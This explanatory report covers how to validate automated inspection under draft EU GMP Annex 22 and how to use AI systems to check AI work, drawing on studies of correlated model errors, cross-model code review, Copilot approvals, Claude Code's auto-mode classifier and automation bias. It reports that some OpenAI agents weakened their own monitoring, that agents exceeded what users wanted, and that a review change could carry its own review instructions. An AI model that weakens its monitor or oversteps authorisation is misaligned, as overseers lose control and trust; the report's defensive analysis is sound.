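Making defects is often quicker than collecting natural ones. *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set for Personnel* describes how hospitals can produce test sets of injectable drugs with any defect at any frequency. The method was for testing people, and the researchers knew of no published case of anyone using such home-made sets to qualify an automated system. A machine might learn or react to a feature that only artificial defects share, such as the straightness of a scratch cut with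 a knife, so the test should include some natural defects.

A test that allows no misses often fails good machines. The table shows how the numbers change if the factory allows one or two misses.

| Misses allowed | Defects needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a machine with a true miss rate of 1% passes | Defects needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
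| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |

A machine five times better than required thus has only a 55% chance of passing the smallest test. If the factory applied that test to ten subgroups, the machine would pass all ten about 0.3% of the time. The factory should therefore reserve strict limits for the few defects that could hurt someone, and use larger samples to test for those.

The factory must also choose the number of defects and allowed misses before it sees any results. A machine that misses 5% of defects has a 5% chance of passing the 59-defect test, but that chance rises to 22% if the factory allows up to five attempts, each with new defects.

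Showing that a machine is very reliable can take an impractical number of trials. Thorsten Roberts, of the US Army's weapons research centre ARDEC, describes inspection equipment that typically had to fail less than once in 1,000 inspections. Showing this with even 80% confidence requires 1,609 inspections without a failure. Each inspection took about an hour, so the test would take about 40 working weeks.

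### Keeping the test data separate

Draft Annex 22 has more clauses on test data than on any other topic. The data must represent the whole intended use, with enough examples in each subgroup. Anyone who leaves out data, such as a supplier dropping blurred photographs, must justify it. PIC/S also advises against using generative AI to produce test data or labels.

The labels must be very reliable, for example verified independently by several experts. If the factory used the first inspector's verdicts as labels, 30% of the defects would be labelled "sound". A machine would then score worse for correctly rejecting those defects, and would get a perfect score if it matched all his verdicts, mistakes included.

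Under clause 6, nobody may use the test data to develop or train the model. The manufacturer either collects the data after training or sets them aside before training. It also restricts access to them and records how often they are used. The same separation applies to physical objects, so if the developers trained the model on photographs of a scratched casing, a new photograph of that casing from another angle generally doesn't belong in the test.

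Someone who has had access to the test data should not help train the model. If a company has too few staff to keep these roles separate, clause 6.5 of the draft lets such a person work on the training only together with a colleague who has not seen the data. The draft calls this the "4-eyes principle". A small company may therefore need a second person when training a model that could replace its human second check.

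The test plan sets out the intended use, the metrics, the acceptance criteria, the test steps and the method for calculating the results. The manufacturer approves it before the test begins. Definitions of the metrics can vary between sources. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, a "false negative" is a good vial that the inspection rated as bad, which is the reverse of the usual meaning. A manager who compared that study's figures with a supplier's could easily confuse misses with false alarms.

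### The Knapp test for injectable drugs

Makers of injectable drugs have compared machines with people in this way for decades. They examine every container for particles such as glass splinters or fibres, but no inspector sees every particle every time. Detection depends on the particle's size and colour, and on whether it happens to drift past while the inspector is looking. USP's *Visual Inspection of Injections*, a guidance chapter of the US pharmacopoeia, therefore treats visual inspection as probabilistic.

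Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published a test based on this in 1980. *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023), from A3P, an association for makers of sterile medicines, describes how the drug company LEO Pharma used the test for a new machine at its French site in Vernouillet. The company assembled a kit in which 10% of the containers held a particle and the rest were good. Five inspectors each examined the whole kit ten times, so every container received 50 verdicts. A container's detection probability is the share of those verdicts that were rejections.

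Containers that inspectors rejected at least 70% of the time are in the reject zone, those they rejected less than 30% of the time are in the acceptance zone, and the rest are in the grey zone. The machine then examines the kit repeatedly, and its average detection rate for containers in the reject zone must be at least as high as the inspectors' average. The following example uses invented numbers for four containers.

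| Container | Rejected by people | Zone | Rejected by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | Reject | 100% |
| B | 80% | Reject | 100% |
| C | 72% | Reject | 60% |
| D | 46% | Grey | 10% |

People average 82.7% on A, B and C, and the machine averages 86.7%. The machine therefore passes, even though it is worse than people on C and much worse on D, which doesn't count towards the average.

This matches the original method. Knapp and Abramson (1990), who extended it to other machines, describe the 1980 procedure as based on human performance and on the probability of rejecting the "must reject" containers. The pharmacopoeias provide less detail about machines. The draft American chapter, open for comment until March 2015, mentioned Knapp tests for determining detection rates but did not explain how to qualify fully automated inspection, according to *USP Chapter <1790> Visual Inspection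 of Injections published*. The corresponding *European Pharmacopoeia* chapter, in force since January 2021, also treats inspection as probabilistic and is not binding.

A machine can pass on its average detection rate and still miss one kind of defect every time. Suppose the reject zone holds 80 containers and people detect 88% of them on average. A machine that detects 72 of them 99% of the time and never detects the other 8 averages 89%, so it passes. Those 8 might be all the containers with glass at the bottom. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) similarly finds the Knapp method useful for calculating such zone averages but inadequate for more detailed analysis.

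IPA's *Visual Inspection of Sterile Products* (2023), a guide from an association of Indian drug manufacturers, avoids this by comparing results for each container. The machine examines each container ten times, and its rejection rate must be at least as high as the inspectors' rate for that container. This would catch the blind spot, but with only ten runs, a machine as good as the inspectors can fail by chance. If people reject each of 80 containers 90% of the time, a machine that does the same has practically no chance of rejecting every container at least 9 times out of 10. It would need a detection rate of almost 99% for an even chance of passing. A factory could instead require a good average for each type of particle, which would reveal the blind spot without requiring near perfection.

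Repeated runs can't replace different containers either. LEO Pharma first ran its kit 50 times, then used Knapp and Abramson's tables to find out how many runs it needed. With 80 containers in the reject zone and a detection rate of 88%, 12 runs are enough, but with 30 containers it takes 31. Both come to roughly 900 inspections, but the 30 containers test the machine on fewer kinds of particle. This matters even more for the AI models that draft Annex 22 allows, which always give the same output for the same input. With such a model, a repeat run adds information only if the container is spun and photographed again.

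LEO Pharma also found that a machine can reject a defective container for the wrong reason. The company's product contains harmless bubbles, so staff checked the saved images to see whether the machine had reacted to the particle or to a bubble. They had about 4,000 image sequences to check in the first tests. Clause 8 of draft Annex 22 requires a similar check for AI. The system must record which features contributed to each decision, for example with a heat map over the image, and someone must review them before approving the test.

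More fundamentally, the Knapp test excludes many of the defects that a second check is needed to catch. It requires the machine to find only those in the reject zone, but the first inspector passes containers in the grey zone much more often. He passes half of the containers with a detection probability of 50%, but only one in twenty of those with a probability of 95%. A poor human panel causes the test to exclude even more defects. If bad lighting lowers the panel's detection of small fibres from 75% to 60%, the fibres drop out of the reject zone and the machine no longer has to find them.

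The test is still good evidence that a machine can replace a single inspector for defects that people usually see. A factory that wants a second checker should also set a criterion for the grey zone, and count how many containers the machine rejects after the first inspector has passed them.

### Letting the machine answer "undecided"

A model that classifies items usually produces a confidence score with each verdict. Under clause 9 of the draft, the manufacturer logs these scores during the test and sets a suitable threshold. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model output "undecided" instead of a verdict. A person can then examine the item.

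This can help a lot, but it makes the miss rate easier to misreport. Suppose the machine on the line would pass 50 of the 250 defects, and that with a threshold it marks 40 of those 50 as undecided, together with 960 sound items. It now wrongly passes only 10. A supplier might divide these by the 210 defects the machine classified and report a miss rate of 4.8%. But a person has to examine the other 40, and if she misses 30% of them, 12 more defects get through. Together, the machine and the person miss 22 of the 250 defects, or 8.8%. The test plan should use this combined rate and also limit how many items the machine may leave undecided, since otherwise its reported performance could improve just because people have to check more of the difficult items.

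The undecided option helps only if the machine uses it when it is likely to be wrong. The tool in Bhandari's example did not flag packaging as unfamiliar, but treated the absence of words it recognized as a sign of low risk. The test should therefore include inputs outside the intended use, such as white casings, to see whether the machine marks them as undecided or passes them with high confidence.

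### The trial run and the decision

After the formal test, the automated checker should run alongside the existing check for a while. It examines every item and records its verdicts, but the inspectors don't see them and keep making decisions as before. Clause 7.1 of draft Annex 22 requires satisfactory performance on new data from the intended use, but the draft has no separate clause on this kind of trial.

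In one month on the inspection line, the two inspectors would reject 227 or 228 of the 250 defects. If the machine's errors are independent of theirs, it would flag about 18 of the 22 or 23 they missed, along with about 960 sound items that both had passed. Experts would then have to check these flagged items to find the 18 defects. If the factory instead assumed that every item the inspectors passed was sound, it would count these 18 defects as false alarms. This is a risk in drug inspection because, as *Automated Visual Inspection* explains, machines can detect much smaller particles than people can, yet the industry still treats human inspection as the gold standard.

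About five defects would get past all three and remain unknown, so the trial can't replace planted defects. Its main use is to find problems that a prepared test set wouldn't contain, such as dust on the lens at the end of a shift or afternoon glare from a window. It should last long enough to include every shift and product, and preferably a change of supplier.

IPA recommends running the product through the machine three times and then having qualified inspectors examine it. The machine must not miss any defect, and it may wrongly reject at most 2.5% of good units, which would be about 1,240 items a month on the inspection line. How strict the rule against misses is depends on how many defects the batch contains. If there are only four, a machine that misses 20% of defects will still catch all four in a single run about 41% of the time.

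The factory then compares the results with the criteria it set at the start. If the machine passes for scratches and dents but fails for cracks, the factory can approve it for the first two and keep a person looking for cracks, though this saves less labour. If the supplier retrains the machine after a failure, the factory needs new test data, because the developers now know which items the machine got wrong. If the trial used a blinded second inspector, it gives little evidence of how the first inspector will behave once he knows a machine checks after him. For the first few weeks, the factory could let the machine make the decisions while the second inspector re-examines a sample of the items it passes.

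### Accepting human review instead of testing

All this testing takes a lot of work, and draft Annex 22 allows manufacturers to do less of it when a model provides input to a person's decision. If "the effort to test such model has been diminished", clause 3.3 requires the manufacturer to include the operator's responsibility in the description of the intended use, and to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 adds that the manufacturer should keep records of this process. Depending on the risk and on how well the manufacturer has tested the model, this may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model".

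Human oversight here takes the place of evidence about the AI. Bhandari calls this a trade in which the person becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. Drapeau finds it sensible because drug manufacturers have always relied on people whose performance varies from day to day, and they manage this through training, procedures and monitoring. He compares the arrangement to the simulations in which staff fill sterile containers with a nutrient medium instead of the drug, to see whether anything grows. These test the room, equipment and operators together, since a good room doesn't help if the operator's technique is poor. He would likewise test a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task.

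Some errors are too rare or varied for anyone to assemble a proper test set, and a reviewer who understands the process may recognise a kind of mistake that nobody thought to test for.

A reviewer reduces errors, but her review alone doesn't show the manufacturer how many remain. The share of cases in which a wrong output gets through is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that she misses. If she misses 30%, a model that is wrong in 2% of cases leaves errors in 0.6% of them, and one that is wrong in 20% leaves errors in 6%. A manufacturer that hasn't tested the model doesn't know which of these applies.

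The reviewer's own miss rate is also hard to establish. The manufacturer has to measure it with the model's wrong answer in front of her, because automation bias may make it much higher than when she works alone. This requires a supply of realistic wrong outputs, and the best way to get those is to test the model and see where it fails. To monitor the reviewer properly, the manufacturer therefore has to do much of the work that clause 3.3 would otherwise save. Drapeau suggests testing whether she can detect specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under normal time pressure. This is far better than asking whether she "understands AI risk", but it is a test with planted errors and needs the same sample sizes as any other such test.

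Even a careful reviewer can't detect some errors by checking outputs one at a time. In Bhandari's example, the quality team approved each classification from the packaging site, and each looked reasonable by itself. The pattern appeared only when someone compared several months of results between sites.

A manufacturer could reasonably use clause 3.3 to reduce testing when the reviewer can check the model's answer against another source. For example, if the software finds a batch number in a document, the reviewer can look at the document. Reduced testing is much harder to justify when the reviewer can only judge whether the answer sounds plausible. The draft doesn't distinguish between these cases or specify how far the manufacturer may reduce testing.

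### The dispute over generative AI

The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, should not be used in critical applications. It allows them in less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

Drapeau explains why language models fit the rest of the draft badly. A manufacturer that buys one usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't prove that the data didn't include the test cases. When asked to explain a conclusion, the model can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how it reached that conclusion. The probabilities it assigns to words don't measure whether a statement is true, so it may not answer "undecided" when it should. The vendor may also change the model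 after the test.

Many commenters on the draft oppose banning a whole technology. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that they want the rules to depend on how critical the use is and what controls surround it. ISPE's *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* asks regulators to clarify that the industry's normal risk management methods also apply to AI.

EMA has taken these objections seriously and held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about guardrails, the technical controls that prevent or catch a model's errors. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the questions for experts included how far guardrails can reliably contain invented data, how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough. The exclusion remains in the published draft, and EMA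 has not announced what, if anything, will replace it.

Variable output seems the weakest reason for the exclusion. A fixed model can give the same wrong answer every time, and human inspectors also vary. The Knapp test exists because an inspector may reject a container one day and pass it the next. A manufacturer could test a language model the same way, by running each test case 50 times and recording how often the model answers correctly.

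Unknown training data is a more serious problem, but the manufacturer can reduce it. Clause 6.1 already allows test data collected after training has finished, and a deviation that happened last week can't have been in the training data of a model released last year. The deviation may still closely resemble older cases in the training data, which would make the test somewhat easier than it looks. The strongest objection is that the vendor can change the model, which can make any test result out of date without the manufacturer noticing. A manufacturer can avoid this if it is able to run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers.

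If EMA allows language models in critical work, Drapeau expects the final safeguard to be a qualified person when a decision is made. Manufacturers would then depend on clauses 3.3 and 10.5 for the systems whose errors are hardest to spot by reading the output.

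## Using one AI system to check the work of another

In software, AI now often does both the work and the checking. A programmer describes a change, a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself) writes it, and another AI system reviews it before it becomes part of the program. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing code, programmers submit each proposed change as a pull request, and many teams require at least one approval before anyone can merge it. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews by its AI reviewer, Copilot, to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent, so the same product can write a change and review it.

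The more errors two AI systems both miss, the less useful one is as a check on the other. The same is true of two human inspectors.

### What counts as a second checker

Suppose the factory replaced its two inspectors with two copies of one camera system that misses 20% of defects. If both copies examined the same photograph and always gave the same output for the same input, the second would miss exactly the defects the first missed. Each month, 50 of the 250 defects would then escape, compared with 23 under two independent inspectors. Cameras from two suppliers would probably do better, but the improvement would be smaller if both suppliers had trained their models on the same photographs.

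Language models behave less uniformly, because the same model can answer differently when asked again. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how much a repeat review finds. A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Claude and models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed them.

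Having Claude review the work in a new session, without the conversation that had produced it, made no clear difference. Two such reviews together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors.

This does not establish that using a different model helps, because two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. A small, cheap Google model, equally unrelated to Claude, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work. The records of Claude's reviews are also weaker. Song discarded one set of Claude's self-reviews because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and could not verify Claude's remaining reviews.

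When the same model did two reviews, both reviews caught 52% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37–46% when different models did them. A second review by the same model can therefore catch some errors that the first missed, and a different model still finds many of the same errors.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

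The models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the other, compared with 13% and 33% for random choice. Some of this gap would exist even between unrelated models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a checker that makes the same error will miss it whatever the reason.

To see why, suppose a checker works out its own answer and objects whenever the maker's differs. It can then catch an error even if its own answer is also wrong, as long as the two wrong answers differ. If the checker is also wrong in half of the cases the maker got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, it misses 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the maker's errors. If it instead picked at random among three wrong answers whenever it was wrong, it would miss only 17%.

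Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. On the larger leaderboard, each factor raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. So the models an organisation would most like to use as checkers are also the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

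Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model marks another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated less accurate models, particularly those from its own company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, so two models don't count as similar just because both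 are usually right. A company that uses an AI judge to pick its new AI checker may therefore choose the candidate that shares most of the judge's mistakes.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so when the vote was wrong, it had usually overruled a correct answer. An organisation with several AI checkers should therefore recheck the work when even one of them objects, although with 15 checkers this would happen very often.

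### Whether to choose the more different or the more accurate model

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to weigh accuracy against difference. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When the two error rates are equal, ρ is the same number as the degree of dependence between two inspectors.

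Suppose that each model accepts 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 13.0% of false claims get past both models. If the organisation replaces the second model with an equally accurate one from another family, and the correlation falls to 0.26, the share falls to 11.1%. A second model that accepts only 20% of false claims would reduce the share almost as much, to 11.2%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. But if the model from the other family accepts 30% of false claims, the share is 12.7%, and most of the improvement is lost.

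The two correlations in this example come from a study by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models from five families, all with downloadable weights, on five sets of true and false claims. They read the models' judgements partly from the written answers and partly from internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

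Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters a great deal. Model family is a poor guide to that choice, so the organisation has to test the actual pair. The models in this study judged fixed claims separately, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model reviews text that another has written.

They also offer a partial test that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. For example, the tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. It can't give the total, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

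### Reviewers that break good code

In most of the inspection examples, a bad second check lets defects through or rejects sound items. An AI reviewer that can edit the work can also introduce new defects. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming puzzles to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program, and the reviewer, which could not run it, either kept it or submitted a revised version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

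| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it fixed 26 that had failed and broke 5 that had passed. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. GPT-5.5 also improved its own work considerably, so a model can usefully review its own code when its first attempt is often wrong.

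A team with access to both models would have done best to let Claude write the program and skip the review. This passed slightly more tests than having Claude review GPT-5.5's work and cost about half as much, $0.23 per task against $0.44. The ranking may not carry over to the newer models that have since replaced both, or from contest puzzles to changes in a large existing program. Still, the experiment is a good reason to let a reviewer object to a change but not rewrite it. GPT-5.5's mistaken corrections would then have been false alarms that somebody could dismiss.

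Too many false alarms also cause problems. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). The agent was allowed to run the programs, but in 168 of the 171 sessions in which it used commands, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that.

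About half of these programs were faulty, far more than most teams would expect. If 50 of 1,000 changes were faulty, an agent with the same error rates would reject all 50 and about 173 good changes. Programmers would soon learn that more than three in four of its rejections were wrong.

Running a program can be a better second check than another model's opinion, because the result doesn't depend on what either model learned in training. This advantage shrinks if the agent that wrote the program also wrote its tests. If the agent treated "within 30 days" as including the 30th day when the customer meant to exclude it, the program and the tests will contain the same mistake, so the tests will pass.

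### Whether an AI reviewer's approval counts

Until recently, an AI reviewer on GitHub could only comment. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval count towards the approvals a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default and still in public preview. Administrators can limit it to certain parts of the code, so a team might accept Copilot's approval for documentation but require a person's for anything that handles payments. If somebody adds to the change after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would.

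Under another GitHub rule, a person who asks Copilot's agent to write a change can't supply one of the project's required approvals for it, so another reviewer has to. This is sensible, because the requester is closer to being the author than an independent checker. The September announcement has no separate rule for Copilot approving its own agent's work. Before turning on Copilot's approvals, an administrator should find out whether such a change could be merged without a second person looking at it.

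GitLab, a competing site, has considered a similar option. Its proposal, *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*, would let each project decide whether the AI reviewer's approval counts. Teams with compliance obligations could still require a person's approval.

Such obligations may come from SLSA, a standard for protecting software against tampering. Level 4 of SLSA's *Source* track requires two or more "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change to a protected version of the code. A programmer who uploads a change needs approval from one other person, but if an agent uploads it under its own identity, two people have to review it. Copilot's approval doesn't count towards the two, however few errors it misses.

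The standard makes an exception for a "trusted robot", automation that an organisation has authorised for a defined purpose. The organisation may let the robot merge changes that two people haven't reviewed, for example when it moves code from one place to another, as long as nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. An organisation could try to fit an AI agent into this exception, although the standard's examples are much narrower tools. Level 4 is also meant to protect against insiders, and a general exception for AI-written code would let one person who controls an agent make changes alone.

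### What Amazon changed

According to press reports in March 2026, Amazon was adding human approvals after AI-assisted changes had contributed to outages of its online shop. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, cites a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved AI-written code.

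Other reports describe a broader measure. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents in which a senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, describes a 90-day programme in which two people review each change to about 335 critical systems. Such a programme would not contradict Amazon's denial, because it would apply to all changes to those systems, not specifically to engineers who use AI.

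Amazon confirms that it added one new human check, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, after an outage of a cost-tracking service in December 2025. It blamed the outage on misconfigured access rather than AI.

The incident that did involve an AI tool also illustrates dependence. An engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An AI reviewer from another supplier, with entirely different training data, might well have approved the advice if it had consulted the same wiki.

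### Letting a classifier approve an agent's actions

A coding agent can do damage before anyone reviews its code, for example by deleting files or sending confidential data to the wrong place. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore used to ask its user before most actions of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

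These percentages alone don't prove that people were careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

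In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow or block an action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

The experiment also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A company that wants a person to catch what the classifier misses will need someone who checks much more carefully than these testers did.

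The case for the classifier is therefore strong when the alternative is a user who clicks through dozens of requests. Auto mode also lets agents work longer without interruption, which could increase the total number of dangerous actions. But since people missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions for the same number to get through.

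The comparison would look different with careful users. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a wrong click could not destroy anything of theirs. An engineer protecting her own company's database might catch far more than 13.6%, and if she caught more than 89%, she would do better than the classifier. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

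The classifier did less well on real cases than in the experiment. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A quick first stage, used alone, would have missed 6.6% of the 52 but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Anthropic added a second stage that reconsiders each block, which led to more misses but far fewer interruptions. A company with more to lose might prefer fewer misses, even if that meant more interruptions.

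In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A user who remembers what she meant has an advantage that better training may not give the classifier.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is thinner and less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios, partly because many of those actions were file edits that never reached it. The account is second-hand and the cases were chosen to be difficult, so the 81% figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. However, the test shows that a miss rate depends heavily on which actions the tester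 counts. Anthropic's 17% covers only actions that the classifier examined, but actions that bypass it can also harm users.

### Keeping the checker out of the maker's reach

Unlike an inspector on a factory line, who can't change how a colleague sees, a coding agent may have access to the files, settings and logs its checker depends on. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. Whatever the reason for such behaviour, the system being checked must not be able to alter its checker, because even an accurate checker is useless if that system can change the checker's instructions or switch it off.

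Some products include part of this separation. The classifier in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. Its default rules also prohibit attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions. But auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, on the grounds that people can review those edits later. A team should therefore keep the checker's settings outside the project.

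When Copilot reviews a pull request, it reads the project's review instructions from the proposed version of the code, not from the version that people have approved. GitHub says this lets programmers test new instructions before merging them. It also means that a change can contain new instructions for its own review. If a project counts Copilot's approvals, the administrator should at least stop Copilot from approving changes to the instruction files, so that a person has to look at them.

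As with the weighing-room scanner, requiring two people to agree to every change to the checker's settings works, provided that the agent can't act as either of them. An agent that runs under an administrator's account has all of her permissions, and the log will record its changes under her name. The agent therefore needs its own account, without permission to change the checker or delete the checker's records.

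## Designing the human check so that people still find errors

A person can approve a machine's output without checking it. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, a person in each session could refuse the dangerous command, but 86% of those commands were not stopped. Researchers have found similar lapses in inspection, process control and radiology. An organisation that keeps a person beside its automated checker should therefore design that person's work as carefully as it tests the machine, and then measure how many errors the person finds.

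### What happens when people check after a machine

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, a task much like the one on the inspection line. About half worked alone. The others received each board after a robot arm had supposedly inspected it and marked the defects in red, and they had to find anything it had missed. The researchers staged the robot's inspections so that they could decide where it failed. It marked every defect in the first 240 images and missed five in the last 80.

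People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of 34% instead of 15%. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it, and said afterwards that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working with the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in.

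The evidence is not strong, since it comes from a small group of students and only five defects. The reported p-value of 0.029 also seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance.

If the effect is real, it has several possible causes. The students may have made less effort because the robot shared the task, or they may have trusted its marks too much. They may also have got used to finding nothing, since those working after the robot had no unmarked defects to find in the first 240 images, compared with 24 defects in every 80 images for a student working alone. The tendency to miss defects when they are rare, known as the low-prevalence effect, could explain much of the result, and planted defects would help counter it.

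On the inspection line, a machine that misses 20% of defects leaves 50 a month for the inspector who checks after it. If she misses 30% of those, 15 escape. If working after the machine doubled her miss rate to 60%, 30 would escape, more than the 23 that get past two independent human inspectors.

### Why adding a second person may not help

The factory might respond by having two people watch the machine. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber. While doing two other tasks, participants could verify its diagnosis by opening two sets of raw data. Some believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

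People working alone fully verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people who thought they had a partner verified 85. The first group checked slightly more over time, and the second slightly less. Counting both partners' checks, a pair verified 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. The system never failed, so the experiment measured only how often people checked.

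In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who worked in pairs and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. But when people in pairs expected individual feedback after the experiment, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

Loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person when each would find nearly all failures alone. Suppose that loafing makes each member of a pair find 25% fewer failures than they would alone, and that their misses are independent. If each would find 60% alone, each finds 45% in the pair, and together they find 1 − 0.55² = 70%. But if each would find 95% alone, each finds about 71% in the pair, and together they find only 92%. With this loss, a pair finds more than one person working alone only if each would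 find less than about 89% of failures alone.

Earlier aviation psychology research on crews and automation bias had a similar result. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared individuals and pairs who monitored events using an automated aid. According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's summary of the study, pairs were no less likely than individuals to overlook a problem the aid had failed to report, or to follow the aid when it was wrong. The researchers did not measure how closely each person monitored the system, so the study cannot show whether the pairs loafed or both members trusted the aid.

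### What wrong suggestions do to experts

A machine can also influence people by giving a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

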